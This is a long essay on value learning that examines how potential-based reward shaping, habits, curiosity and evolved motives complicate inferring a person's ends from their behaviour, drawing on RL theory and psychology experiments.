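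In the bakery example, k is the advantage of a trip to the bakery and back over staying in, so going out is best exactly when k is positive. For the bread lover, k is 1, but suppose he stays at home every morning out of habit. A learner that assumes he plans perfectly must infer that k is zero or negative.

Shaping cannot change k, so no rule for removing shaping can remove this mistake. The learner has to explain the habit through the essential part of the reward. If it still gives eating bread a reward of 1 and the walk home 0, it must give staying in a reward of at least 0.53. If it gives both staying in and the walk home 0, it cannot give bread a reward above 0. The bread lover therefore seems either to like being at home or to be indifferent to bread, perhaps even to dislike it. A machine that inferred he liked being at home might have bread delivered, which would suit him only by accident,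 while one that inferred he disliked bread would cancel the delivery.

Allowing for random mistakes doesn't solve the problem. Under Boltzmann rationality, the odds of choosing one action over another are e raised to the difference between their advantages. With k = 1, staying in has an advantage of −0.53, so the learner predicts that he will go out on about 63% of mornings. If he goes out on only 10%, the learner infers that k is about −2.2. If he goes out on only 1%, the estimate falls to −4.6. The learner treats a stronger habit as a stronger preference, and more data only makes it more confident.

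A habit that agrees with the best plan is harder to notice. If the bread lover goes to the bakery every morning without thinking, his behaviour fits his true reward perfectly, and the learner has no errors to explain. The learner may still overestimate how much he likes bread. If he goes on 99% of mornings, the Boltzmann model gives a k of about 8.7 instead of 1. But the best policy stays the same, and the habit causes trouble only if he stops liking bread and still goes to the bakery.

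### Making the outcome unwanted

Psychologists test for habits by training an action that leads to an outcome, making the outcome unwanted, and seeing whether the action persists. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them another food that did not depend on pressing. They then gave some rats an aversion to the food they had worked for and others an aversion to the free food, by pairing eating the food with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill.

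In the final test, pressing the lever produced no food, so the rats could not learn from receiving the unwanted food that pressing was no longer worthwhile. Rats with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less than the others, so they must have connected the lever with that food and taken its new value into account. Their pressing was therefore at most partly a habit.

Later experiments found that more training could change this. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports that rats work less for a devalued food after moderate training but keep pressing after extensive training. In one experiment that *Dopamine role in learning and action inference* replots, the initial effect of devaluation depended on whether rats had earned 120 or 360 rewards during training. But *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual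 Action* points out that in many other studies actions remained sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training. One possible reason is choice, since de Wit and colleagues cite evidence that rats trained with two possible responses stay goal-directed.

An animal may also persist because it has not yet learned that it dislikes the outcome. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for a sugar solution. After a single pairing of the sugar with illness, the rats performed the second action less but the first as often as before. In another experiment, rats that tasted the sugar again before the test did perform the first action less. The rate of the first action therefore depended on a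 value that the rats had to update by tasting the sugar, so the action was not simply a habit.

The test has a further ambiguity for people. If the bread lover comes to dislike bread and still walks to the bakery, he is no longer going for the bread, but the test doesn't show whether he is acting out of habit or for another reason, such as enjoying the walk.

### Attempts to train habits in people

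De Wit and colleagues tried to produce habits in five experiments with 304 people in total. In each experiment, they compared shorter with longer training, and after training they made one outcome worthless or unwanted while leaving another unchanged.

| Task | How the outcome lost its value | People | Training compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a pedal to avoid a shock | Disconnect one electrode | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal |
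| Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise | Remove one earpiece | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal |
| Press a key to win tokens | Announce that some tokens now lose points | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per signal |
| Press a key for chocolate or corn chips | Eat one snack until full | 64 | About 1,900 or 8,600 presses |
| Press a key for chocolate or popcorn | Eat one snack until full | 51 | About 2,100 or 11,400 presses |

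None of the experiments showed that longer training made people less flexible. In the shock experiment, responses fell by 74% on the side that was now safe and by 2% on the other, with no significant difference between the training groups. The noise experiment came closest to showing an effect, but the people with the most training adjusted at least as well as those with less. In each of the last three experiments, the data were about four times as likely if training made no difference to the effect of devaluation as if it did.

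The two snack experiments closely followed a 2009 study by Tricomi and colleagues, the only earlier experiment to produce habits in people through longer training. That study tested 31 people in a brain scanner, and De Wit and colleagues suggest that the scanner's noise and stress may have made habits more likely. They added a faster test to their final experiment, in which each picture appeared for only 0.8 seconds. On average, people pressed for the snack they still wanted on 22 of 27 occasions and for the one they no longer wanted on fewer than 3.

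These failures don't show that people lack habits. Participants in all five experiments still made some responses for the devalued outcome, though longer training did not increase them. Three days may also be too short, since de Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which new habits took 66 days to form on average, ranging from 18 to 254. They also describe a field experiment in which people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate more of it there even when it was stale, but the habit did not predict how much stale popcorn they ate in a meeting room. A liking for stale popcorn doesn't easily explain this, although a learner could still fit the data by assuming that people like it only in cinemas.

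More recent methods have had some success. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* used a phone game and found that longer training made participants less sensitive to devaluation. Participants who engaged more with the game were more likely to stay goal-directed, even though they received more training and rewards. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* produced inflexible responses in about an hour. However, it excluded about half of the participants in one experiment and 30% in another, and did not check the results against habits in everyday life.

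The laboratory evidence gives us little idea of how much everyday behaviour is habitual. It does suggest that people adjust well right after someone tells or shows them that an outcome is worthless. A learner that watches someone's mornings for a year will see few such moments and a lot of repetition.

De Wit and colleagues acknowledge a further difficulty in interpreting all these tests. Someone who keeps responding for a devalued outcome may have a strong habit or weak goal-directed control, and the behaviour looks the same in both cases.

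### Many planners for the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann state this difficulty in its most general form in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They call a planner and a reward compatible if together they produce the policy a person actually follows. Any reward is compatible with some planner, such as one that ignores the reward and returns that policy.

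The table gives four compatible pairs for the bread lover who stays in. The first three work for anyone's behaviour.

| Planner | Reward | What he seems to want |
|---|---|---|
| Returns his actual behaviour for any reward | 0 for everything | Nothing |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else | To do exactly what he does |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else | To do anything else |
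| Plans well but stays in out of habit | 1 for eating bread | Bread |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the first three pairs degenerate, and none of them is a plausible account of a whole person. But if Miller and colleagues are right about habits, the planner in the first pair is a good description of a habit that has taken over completely. Such a habit produces the same action whatever the person wants, so the action is no evidence of what they want. Reading everything a person does as an end, as in the second pair, is the opposite mistake.

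Watching people in more environments helped with the ambiguities that shaping creates, but it may not help here, because the planner in the first row can return whatever the person does in every environment. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier theorem to show that, if the uncertainty leaves every reward possible, any policy a machine follows will have a loss under some reward that is at least half the largest loss possible for any policy.

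We might hope to reject the degenerate pairs by preferring simple explanations. In the earlier discussion of simplicity, the aim was to find the simplest reward in a shaping class. Here, the planner counts as well, and the measure is the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. The argument that this fails has three steps:

1. Anyone who has a compatible pair can work out the person's policy by applying the planner to the reward. A program for the pair is therefore almost a program for the policy, and no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
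2. Each degenerate pair takes only a few extra instructions to build from the policy. The degenerate pairs are therefore among the simplest.
3. The true pair probably contains a lot of information that is not in the policy, such as how irrational the person is in each situation. The true pair is therefore probably more complex than the degenerate ones.

Simplicity also cannot distinguish the woman who loves coffee from the one who hates it and plans to minimise her reward. Reversing the sign of every reward, and having the planner change the signs back, takes only a few extra instructions, so the two combinations of planner and reward are almost equally simple.

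Armstrong and Mindermann prove the first two steps only for programming languages in which the basic operations, such as finding the action with the highest reward, are short. This seems a fair restriction, since we could otherwise invent a language in which the true pair had the shortest description. The third step is a conjecture, supported by examples such as anchoring, in which irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay. A full account of a person's planner would have to state the size of this effect in every case and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. If someone found a short theory of human error, the third step would be in doubt, but the sign-reversed pair would remain.

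### Modest assumptions about error

The usual reply is that a learner doesn't have to consider every possible planner. Armstrong and Mindermann agree, and hope that a few assumptions about planners and rewards will let it infer the rest from enough data. People constantly judge what others want and what mistakes they make, and these judgments often agree. Since the theorem applies to people too, they must share assumptions that they did not learn from behaviour alone. Researchers have already built learners that infer a person's preferences together with a specific bias, such as planning only a few steps ahead.

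An assumption can rule out absurd planners without helping the learner recognise habits. A reader commenting on *Reward learning summary*, a post about the same theorem, suggests favouring planners that would earn a high reward on average if the reward they pursued were chosen at random. This counts heavily against a planner that ignores its reward or always picks the worst action. But someone who plans well apart from a few habits scores only slightly lower than someone who always plans well, so the assumption would, if anything, favour the perfect planner and make the learner more likely to interpret a habit as a preference.

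A learner could do better with a more specific assumption that includes habit strength in its model of the person, so that the odds of going out depend on both the advantage of going out and how often the person has gone out before. Suppose the bread lover moves to a new flat, just as close to a bakery, and at first goes out on 63% of mornings instead of 10%. If his old habit does not carry over, the learner can infer from the new mornings that k is 1 and attribute the difference to habit. The popcorn experiment suggests that a change of place can weaken a habit.

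This looks like a good answer to the problem of habits, but it relies on changes that separate habit from preference. In a settled life the two go together, because people who prefer to stay in have also had the most practice at it. The assumption can also be wrong in a way that behaviour does not reveal. The new flat may have a nicer route to the bakery, or he may have come to enjoy his mornings at home by repeating them. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a learner with the wrong model can make disastrous decisions with high confidence. Habits have been hard to produce in the laboratory, so nobody can yet say with much confidence how much weight a learner should give them.

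### Asking for reasons

Asking the bread lover why he stays at home may not help, because people may explain their habits much as a learner that assumes rational choice would. *Rationalization is rational* (Cushman, 2020) discusses cases in which someone acts first and then makes up beliefs and desires that would have made the action rational. The bread lover might say that he values a quiet morning, having inferred that reward from his own behaviour. His answer would then repeat the learner's mistake while appearing to be independent evidence for the learner's conclusion.

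Cushman thinks rationalisation is useful because habits and other influences that do not involve reasoning can still contain good information. Someone who works out a reason for a habit can then use that information in later decisions. This fits the idea that habits often begin as deliberate choices. If the bread lover first stayed in because the bakery's bread was bad, his habit preserves something he once knew, and "I don't care for that bakery" would be a sensible conclusion. The same conclusion would be false if he first stayed in because he had a broken leg.

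Critics doubt that the benefits are so general. *Rationalization in the pejorative sense* (2020) argues that making up reasons after acting is not the typical form of rationalisation, and that Cushman's account obscures some of rationalisation's harms. *Rationalization and self-sabotage* (2020) argues that rationalisation typically introduces errors into the picture of the world that people need for planning. Either way, to tell whether someone's stated reason for a habit is accurate, we would need to know how the habit began.

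People's answers can still give a learner evidence that it can't get from their behaviour. If a man says he misses fresh bread, the learner has some reason to suspect a habit. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's judgments of their own values change with details as small as the order of the questions. A learner would therefore need a model of how people answer as well as of how they act. Cushman's account also raises the harder possibility that people adopt the desires they make up. The man may not have liked quiet mornings when he first gave them as his reason, but he may like them by the time the learner asks again.

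## Ends that are removed as shaping

Removing shaping can take out something a person values for its own sake, even if we know the person's reward exactly. This is the opposite of the error a learner makes when it mistakes a habit for a preference, which adds a false end to the essential part.

### A routine without alternatives

Suppose the person in the bakery example, who gets a reward of 1 for eating bread and 0 for everything else, can no longer stay at home and has to keep walking to the bakery and back.

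The value of a state, V(s), is the reward for the next step plus γ times the value of the state that follows. Each state here has only one next step, so we can rearrange this to recover the reward:

r(s, s′) = V(s) − γV(s′).

With the potential Φ = −V, the shaping reward γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) equals V(s) − γV(s′), which is the person's entire reward. The rules that pick the smallest or the sparsest member of a class therefore assign 0 to both steps, and the pleasure of eating disappears. Someone who hated bread, with a reward of −1 for eating it, would have the same essential part.

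Jenner and colleagues proved more generally that, with discounting and bounded rewards, a reward is pure shaping exactly when all infinite paths from the same state have the same return. In a deterministic world with no choices, only one path leads from each state, so every reward is pure shaping.

The reason is that shaping includes whatever cannot affect a choice, so the essential part contains only what can. In the original example, that was how much better going out was than staying in. Without the option to stay in, there is nothing to compare going out with. The rule from Gleave and colleagues would still give eating a reward of 0.275 if we assigned 0 to the impossible steps, but only because it compares eating with things the person cannot do.

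Some of the reward can remain when the outcome depends on chance. Suppose the bakery is sold out on half of the days, when the person gets a reward of 0. Removing the shaping for Φ = −V now leaves 0.5 for finding bread and −0.5 for finding none, and no potential can remove the difference of 1 between them. The difference should remain, because it would matter to anyone who gained control over the baking. But the person still has no choices to make, so a learner could not discover the difference from their behaviour.

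Many good things come to people whatever they do. For example, someone might love the sound of the sea and live on an island where they can hear it everywhere. If the sound adds 1 to the reward of every step, this reward counts as shaping, with a potential of −10 in every state when γ is 0.9. The islander's choices may show that they like bread, but will show that they love the sound of the sea only if they can leave the island.

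### Caring only about the result

Sometimes people care only about a result, not how they reach it. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) gives chess, tennis and freestyle swimming as examples, and contrasts them with gymnastics, figure skating and diving, where the performance itself matters.

They express this attitude as an axiom called path-obliviousness. Roughly, if two courses of action lead to the same final states with the same probabilities, swapping one for the other never changes a preference. They add this to the standard axioms for rational choice under uncertainty and assume that every state can be reached from some starting state. They then prove that the person's utility for any path is

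U(last state) − U(first state)

for some function U of states. Each step therefore has a reward of U(s′) − U(s), without discounting. This is potential shaping with Φ = U, so if we remove it everywhere, someone who cares only about the end result seems to have no ends at all.

A woman restoring an old boat might care only about its condition when she stops work. The boat is worth 1 to her as a wreck, 4 with a sound hull and 10 when finished. The table shows her rewards before and after we remove the shaping in two ways.

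| Step | Original reward | Φ = U everywhere | Φ = U, but 0 at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the hull | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Finish the boat | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Stop work on the finished boat | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 9 | 0 | 10 |

In the third column, she is indifferent between finishing the boat and leaving it as a wreck, so the operation has changed which policies are best. It violates the requirement that Φ be zero at terminal states. The last column meets this requirement, and she receives a final reward equal to the boat's condition. Her total is 1 higher than in the original because the wreck started out worth 1, but that difference is the same whatever she does.

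This answer works well when we know where the end is, but people's projects don't always have a clear end. The woman's boat, for example, may need repairs for as long as she owns it. Some designers also ignore the condition on purpose. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) gives up the guarantee that the best policy stays the same in return for faster learning.

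Discounting offers another way to keep her concern for the boat. We can split each reward into two parts:

U(s′) − U(s) = [γU(s′) − U(s)] + (1 − γ)U(s′).

The part in square brackets is discounted potential shaping. Removing it leaves her with (1 − γ)U(s′) on every step, which is a tenth of the boat's condition if γ is 0.9. The finished boat then earns her 1 per step forever, for a discounted sum of 10. Her end is still in the reward, but it now looks like steady enjoyment of the boat instead of concern with how it turns out. The more patient she is, the smaller this enjoyment looks on each step. If γ is 0.99, the finished boat earns her only 0.1 per step.

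### How well a life goes

*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that potential shaping keeps the returns of all policies in the same order. But we can raise or lower all the returns by any amount by choosing the potential of the starting state.

Suppose the bread lover, with the original option of staying in, has a neighbour whose reward is lower by 2 on every step, perhaps because of constant pain. The neighbour gets −1 for eating and −2 otherwise. Both do best by going to the bakery repeatedly, which gives the bread lover a return of 5.26 and the neighbour a return of −14.74. The two rewards belong to the same shaping class, so any rule that picks one member of the class as the essential part picks the same one for both people.

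The extreme case is to use the optimal value function as the potential. *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (2019) points out that this makes the optimal value of every state zero. The best life open to each person then scores 0, whether that life is wonderful or barely tolerable.

Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, raises the same difficulty for the welfare of programs. Adding a large enough constant makes all of an agent's rewards positive without changing its behaviour, so it is unclear where good welfare ends and bad welfare begins. An agent that could end its own existence would be an exception. If ending counts as 0, the agent does better by stopping when its future return is negative, so the constant affects its choice. Most choices to leave something are less informative, as when a man quits his job and shows that he expects something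 better elsewhere, but not that the job was bad for him.

Perhaps the level is not what we should care about. Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, argue that happiness cannot simply be reward, partly because adding a constant to every reward changes nothing important about the agent's problem. They define an agent's happiness at each step as

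r + γV̂(new history) − V̂(old history),

where V̂ is the agent's own estimate of its future return. This is the reward plus potential shaping, with V̂ as the potential. It measures how much better things went than the agent expected. In one of their examples, a passenger gets a free drink just before hearing that the plane's engines have failed. The drink is a reward, but the news lowers her expectations so much that she is unhappy overall.

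An agent that knows its world therefore has an average happiness of zero. The person with no choice but to visit the bakery would have a happiness of zero on every step, including while eating. Daswani and Leike connect this with evidence that people often return to a baseline level of happiness after winning a lottery or having a serious accident, though they admit that their definition does not explain why baselines differ.

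They also tested the definition on data from 18,420 people who played a gambling game on their phones and reported how happy they felt. The definition's average correlation with the reports was 0.56, compared with 0.59 for a model based on accumulated reward. They call the result inconclusive, because expected rewards in the game were close to zero and the two models made similar predictions.

Someone who accepts this definition may not mind losing the level of return. But if the pleasure of eating bread is good in itself, it is still good when the person expects it. A defender of the assumption could reply that a list of someone's ends need not measure how well their life is going. This seems right, but it limits how the list can be used. If a machine could relieve only one person's pain, the essential parts would give it no reason to help the neighbour before the bread lover.

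### Curiosity as a guide to reward

Curiosity is a harder case because it affects many choices and is often useful. Researchers give programs a form of it, called intrinsic motivation, by adding rewards for things like visiting new places or making surprising observations. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) analyses these rewards as a kind of shaping.

They begin with an agent that does not know which world it is in. It assigns a prior probability to each possible world and updates these probabilities as it learns. They then treat the agent's whole history of observations, actions and rewards as part of its state, so learning something moves the agent to a new state even if it stays in the same place. A potential can depend on this history, and the shaping reward has the usual form.

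For example, a common curiosity reward is information gain, the entropy H before an observation minus the entropy after it, where entropy measures how uncertain the agent is. Without discounting, this reward is exactly potential shaping with Φ = −H.

Lidayan and colleagues illustrate the usefulness of information with a caterpillar on a weed. Eating the weed gives a reward of 21 per step. A nearby bush has a 10% chance of giving 150 per step and otherwise gives nothing, and each walk between the plants gives a reward of −5. With a discount factor of 0.95, staying on the weed forever has a return of 420. Going to the bush, and coming back if it has no food, has an expected return of about 600. But an algorithm that plans as if it will never learn anything compares 420 for staying on the weed with 280 for moving to the bush for good, so the caterpillar never checks the bush. A reward for exploring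 can correct this mistake.

On this account, information is valuable to the extent that it raises the agent's expected return. Exploring an empty part of a maze has value because it narrows the search, while watching random images on a television has none.

Lidayan and colleagues proved that shaping based on the agent's history never changes which way of learning is best, and that no other kind of added reward can guarantee this. A separate result covers an agent looking for a fixed policy instead of a way of learning. If Φ is bounded and never decreases during training, the best policies with the bonus eventually come arbitrarily close to the best policies without it.

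They compared bonuses paid directly with bonuses paid through a potential in four tasks.

| Task | Bonus paid directly | Bonus paid through a potential |
|---|---|---|
| Two slot machines that pay 10% and 90% of the time, with ten pulls | Pulls of the first machine to pay. The agent sticks with it even if it is the worse one. | The same count. The agent improves faster and still reaches the best strategy. |
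| 100 levers, one of which pays 10 | Variety in the last ten pulls. The agent keeps leaving the right lever. | Number of different levers tried. The agent explores more, then settles on the right lever. |
| Mountain car, where the car must build up speed to leave a valley | Distance from the lowest point. The agent avoids the goal to collect more bonuses. | Greatest distance so far, smoothed. The agent reaches the goal sooner. |
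| Eight places, with a reward in the last and a random "television" near the start | Errors in predicting what comes next. The agent watches television. | Novelty of the place plus the best accuracy so far. The agent finds the reward faster. |

In mountain car, using the current distance as the potential was safe but did not help, possibly because the agent lost the bonus whenever the car rolled back to build up speed. The greatest distance reached so far never falls, so with that as the potential, the agent could keep the bonus.

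These experiments show that curiosity can work purely as guidance, but not that human curiosity does, because the researchers chose the rewards and knew from the start that only the lever or the goal mattered.

### Knowledge for its own sake

Many people would say that understanding the world is good in itself. *Broad brain networks support curiosity-motivated incidental learning of naturalistic dynamic stimuli* gives the example of Stephen Hawking's *A Brief History of Time*, which sold more than 10 million copies. For most of its readers, knowing how physicists hope to unify the forces of nature has no practical use.

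Information gain has the same form as the rewards for restoring the boat, with U = −H. Removing the shaping might therefore remove understanding as an end for someone who values it for its own sake. The terminal condition can again preserve this end by leaving a final reward that depends on how much the person still does not know. In the slot-machine task, however, Lidayan and colleagues set the potential to zero after the last pull because the agent can collect no more reward. This is appropriate if knowledge is only a means, but not if it is also an end, as it is for a dying physicist who wants to know whether a theory is true.

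The best reply in defense of the assumption is that such a physicist's curiosity would change her choices. She might spend her last week reading about the theory instead of doing something she otherwise enjoys more. Shaping cannot change which choices are best, so this curiosity is not shaping and stays in the essential part.

*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) supports the reply by showing what it takes to turn curiosity into shaping. In its method, the agent receives curiosity bonuses as usual until the last step, when they are all deducted from its reward. If it has received bonuses of 1, 1/2 and 1/3 for three visits to a place, the final deduction without discounting is 1.83. The bonuses can still guide the agent while it learns, but they add nothing to its total reward. The method works for any bonus that does not depend on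 the agent's future actions.

Forbes and colleagues tested this on a grid where the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They also tried a version that subtracts the average bonus from each bonus, so that the final deduction is close to zero on average. With the largest bonuses, agents using that version learned the task in 1.26 million steps, versus 6.07 million for agents that kept their bonuses, and took shorter routes, averaging 51 steps instead of 62. In a smaller task, agents that kept their curiosity bonuses explored the edge of a cliff and never reached the goal, while agents with the adjusted version did as well as agents without the bonuses.

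Curiosity became harmless only after the researchers added a penalty to offset its reward. People don't seem to face such a penalty. Someone can enjoy an evening reading about black holes without having that pleasure cancelled later, so human curiosity probably isn't pure shaping.

Experiments also suggest that curiosity persists when information is useless. *The effect of noninstrumental information on reward learning* (Embrey, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes people's desire to know the outcomes of future events they cannot change. *Broad brain networks* cites studies in which people accepted a small loss or the risk of an electric shock to get useless information. According to *Do goldfish like to be informed?*, other mammals and birds also choose options that tell them whether food is coming, even when they cannot act on the information and may give up a good deal to get it. A learner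 given choices like these as data would have to include something like a liking for information in the essential part of the reward.

The reply is less helpful when curiosity and other interests favour the same choice. A caterpillar that cares only about food should look at the bush. One that also loved discovery would look too, as would one that disliked discovery, provided the dislike reduced its return by less than 180. We can tell these caterpillars apart only by changing the odds. If the chance of food fell to 1%, looking would lower the expected return by about 45, so only a caterpillar that valued discovery more than that would look.

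Curiosity can also stop affecting choices. Once the agent in the lever task has tried all 100 levers, its potential stays at 100. With a discount factor of 0.9, the bonus is then 0.9 × 100 − 100, or −10, on every step, whatever the agent does. A learner that began watching at this point would find no sign of curiosity in the agent's choices. The same could be true of a woman who loved exploring her town when she was young and now knows every street. And if a person would learn the same things at the same times whatever they did, their love of learning would have no effect on their choices, like the islander's love of the sea.

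Curiosity's place in the essential part of the reward also does not show that it is an end. Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, found that people searching for money explored too much and were drawn to new places even when this did not help. Their model suggests that the pull of novelty depends on how optimistic people are about finding larger rewards, which makes novelty-seeking look more like a means. *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty* also found that people valued information beyond its use for earning money, and suggests that this bias may be useful in natural settings, where the practical value of information can be too difficult to work out.

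If so, some useless curiosity may be a means that people keep pursuing where it no longer works. It would still change their choices, so it would remain in the essential part, along with the physicist's wish to understand. The reward alone would not show which of the two was an end.

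## Inborn motives as evolution's guidance

People who explore too much in a laboratory game gain nothing they want from the extra exploration, but curiosity may have helped their ancestors survive and have children. The same may be true of a taste for sugar or a wish for company. So before we remove the guidance from a person's reward function, we have to decide whether we mean guidance towards what the person wants or towards reproduction.

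### Rewards judged by whole lives

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, give a precise account of how a reward can guide an agent towards something the agent does not pursue. A fitness function F assigns one number to an agent's whole life, such as how many children it had. The agent never learns from this number. It starts life with a reward function r and learns to collect as much reward as it can. The best reward function is the one that leads to the highest average fitness:

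r* = arg max E[F(h)], taken over all the reward functions r on offer.

Here h is the history of a life in which the agent learns from r, and the average is over chance events and the environments the agent might be born into.

Singh and colleagues search for the best reward function, and within that search, each agent spends its life searching for a good policy by learning which states and actions have high value. The researchers expected the best reward to reflect what all the environments have in common, such as the need to eat, and the learned values to reflect what differs between them, such as where the food is.

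One candidate is a fitness-based reward, which depends only on whether an event adds to fitness. Since the search includes this reward, the best reward in the search can never do worse than it. The experiments tested whether another reward could do better.

In the first experiment, an agent lived for 75,000 steps on a 6 by 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Eating stopped its hunger for one step, and every step without hunger added 1 to its fitness. Drinking added nothing to its fitness, but the agent could not eat while thirsty. After it drank, thirst returned with probability 0.1 on each step. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, and the table gives the best.

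| State | Fitness per step | Best reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry but not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Thirsty but not hungry | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 1 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry almost all the time, so the most important difference is the 0.04 between the first two rows, which is a penalty for thirst. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one had such a penalty. When the penalty was too large, agents avoided thirst but did not eat often enough.

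In the second experiment, the agent had to open one of two boxes and eat the food inside before it escaped. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best of about 54,000 reward functions made opening a box slightly less unpleasant than anything else a hungry agent could do. Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, which looked like play. When food appeared, they already knew how to get it, whereas agents with a fitness-based reward still had to learn.

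Singh and colleagues later added an experiment in which curiosity mattered more than food. A bird looks for a worm at the end of one of three corridors. Once it eats the worm, another appears in a different corridor, and the bird can't see it until it gets there. The bird also has a poor model of the world, which leads it to expect worms where it found them before. The researchers considered rewards of the form

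r = a × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + b × (1 − 1/c),

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. The second term rewards the bird for doing something it has not done recently. In lives of 10,000 steps, birds with a reward only for eating caught an average of 1.09 worms, because most of them got stuck. Birds that moved at random caught 60.5. Birds with the best reward caught 408.7, and that reward had a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on novelty.

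The researchers searched through lists of reward functions for these agents rather than evolving them, and used food as a stand-in for reproduction. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (2024) comes closer to the biological process. Its agents inherit their parents' reward functions with small mutations and die of hunger or old age, so the survival of a reward does not depend on a central score.

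Animals seem to have inborn rewards for things other than food and sex. According to Singh and colleagues, hungry rats will sometimes explore a new space instead of eating, and monkeys will press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Experiments suggest that exploring keeps its appeal even after it stops leading to food, which we would not expect if animals had learned to value it only as a way to get food. Children also start exploring too soon after birth to have learned such a connection. Exploring therefore seems to be rewarding in itself, not just valued because it leads to other rewards.

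### Why the best reward depends on the agent

A bird can catch more worms when its reward is mostly for something else. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) explain this by the bird's limits. They study artificial agents, with a designer's goal in place of fitness, and suggest that a reward different from that goal helps an agent only if the agent is limited in some way.

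To test this, they let the bird see the worm but varied how many steps ahead it could plan. The bird never needed to look more than eight steps ahead to find a meal, so with eight or more steps of planning, a reward only for eating was already optimal. With no planning, the bird moved at random whatever its reward. Between these extremes, adding a reward for novelty helped a great deal, in some cases as much as planning two steps further ahead.

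A bird with different limits needs a different reward. In one environment, the bird could not tell two places in a dark room apart, so its plans for crossing the room failed. When rewarded only for eating, it kept entering and leaving the room on the same side and caught about 14 worms per 1,000 steps. The best reward included a large penalty for being where the bird's predictions were poor. Birds with this reward went around the room and caught about 90 worms per 1,000 steps, close to the most a bird could catch without entering the room. An observer might conclude that these birds disliked the dark, which would be a roughly accurate description of their reward.

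Singh and colleagues quote a similar conclusion from Samuelson and Swinkels, two economists who studied the evolution of human preferences. For a person who fully understood how the world works, the most successful aim would be to "maximize the expected number of your descendants". People lack that understanding, so caring directly about eating and sex can be an advantage.

We therefore cannot infer the measure of fitness from an inborn motive without knowing the creature's limits. Two species could live in the same place and have the same measure of fitness, yet do best with different rewards because one of them remembers more.

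### The argument from reproduction

These results suggest an argument against the assumption that the essential part of a reward lists a person's ends:

1. People enjoy sweetness, play and company because those motives helped their ancestors to reproduce.
2. The motives are therefore guidance towards reproductive success.
3. According to the assumption, a person's terminal values are what remains after we remove the guidance.
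4. If we remove all of this guidance, only reproductive success remains.
5. Few people hold reproductive success as their final end.

The fifth step is hard to deny. Many people use contraception, and few of those who want children want as many descendants as possible. Even parents who would give up almost anything for their children usually care about those children, not about how common their own genes become.

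The first step is plausible for hunger and sex but more speculative for motives such as a love of music, which could be a by-product of other abilities. This uncertainty doesn't help the assumption much, because even if only half of our inborn motives evolved as guidance, removing them would still take away many things that people value for their own sake.

The weak point is the move from the second step to the fourth, because it uses "guidance" in a broader sense than the 1999 theorem. Potential shaping leaves the best policies unchanged, but the best evolved rewards can change them. In the food and water experiment, an agent that never eats or drinks and one that never eats but drinks whenever it can both have a fitness of zero, so a fitness-based reward gives them the same return. The evolved reward gives the second agent a higher return because it is thirsty less often. Potential shaping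 never changes the difference in return between two policies that start in the same state, so no potential can turn one of these rewards into the other.

Singh and colleagues give two further reasons why shaping could not replace inborn motives. First, a shaping reward's influence fades as the agent learns, as Wiewiora's result implies, whereas curiosity seems to last as long as hunger does. In the experiment with empty boxes, a shaping reward for opening them would have had to keep its influence for 10,000 steps without food. Second, shaping is of little use to a creature that can't find the best policy. The bird that gets stuck is already following the best plan under its faulty model, so it needs a reward that makes a different plan best.

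Applying the rules for removing shaping to a brain's reward function would therefore leave a person's thirst and most of their curiosity in the essential part, rather than reduce the function to reproductive success. This answers the argument but makes the assumption less attractive. We wanted to separate means from ends, but the calculation leaves nearly all inborn motives together, including a craving for sugar that the person might be glad to lose.

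### Happiness as guidance

Happiness is a harder case, because many people consider it the clearest example of something worth having for its own sake. *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (Rayo and Becker, 2007) models it as a tool for ranking actions. A 2005 draft illustrates the model with a person gathering fruit. Natural selection is the employer, who wants as much fruit as possible and chooses how happy each harvest makes the gatherer. Rayo and Becker stress that the employer is only a metaphor.

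The gatherer's happiness can't go above 1 or below 0, and the gatherer can't distinguish two plans if their expected happiness is too similar. The best use of this range is to put the whole change in happiness where it separates the best plan from slightly worse ones. In the limit, as the gatherer's judgment becomes very fine, happiness is 1 if the harvest is at least the best plan's average yield, and 0 otherwise.

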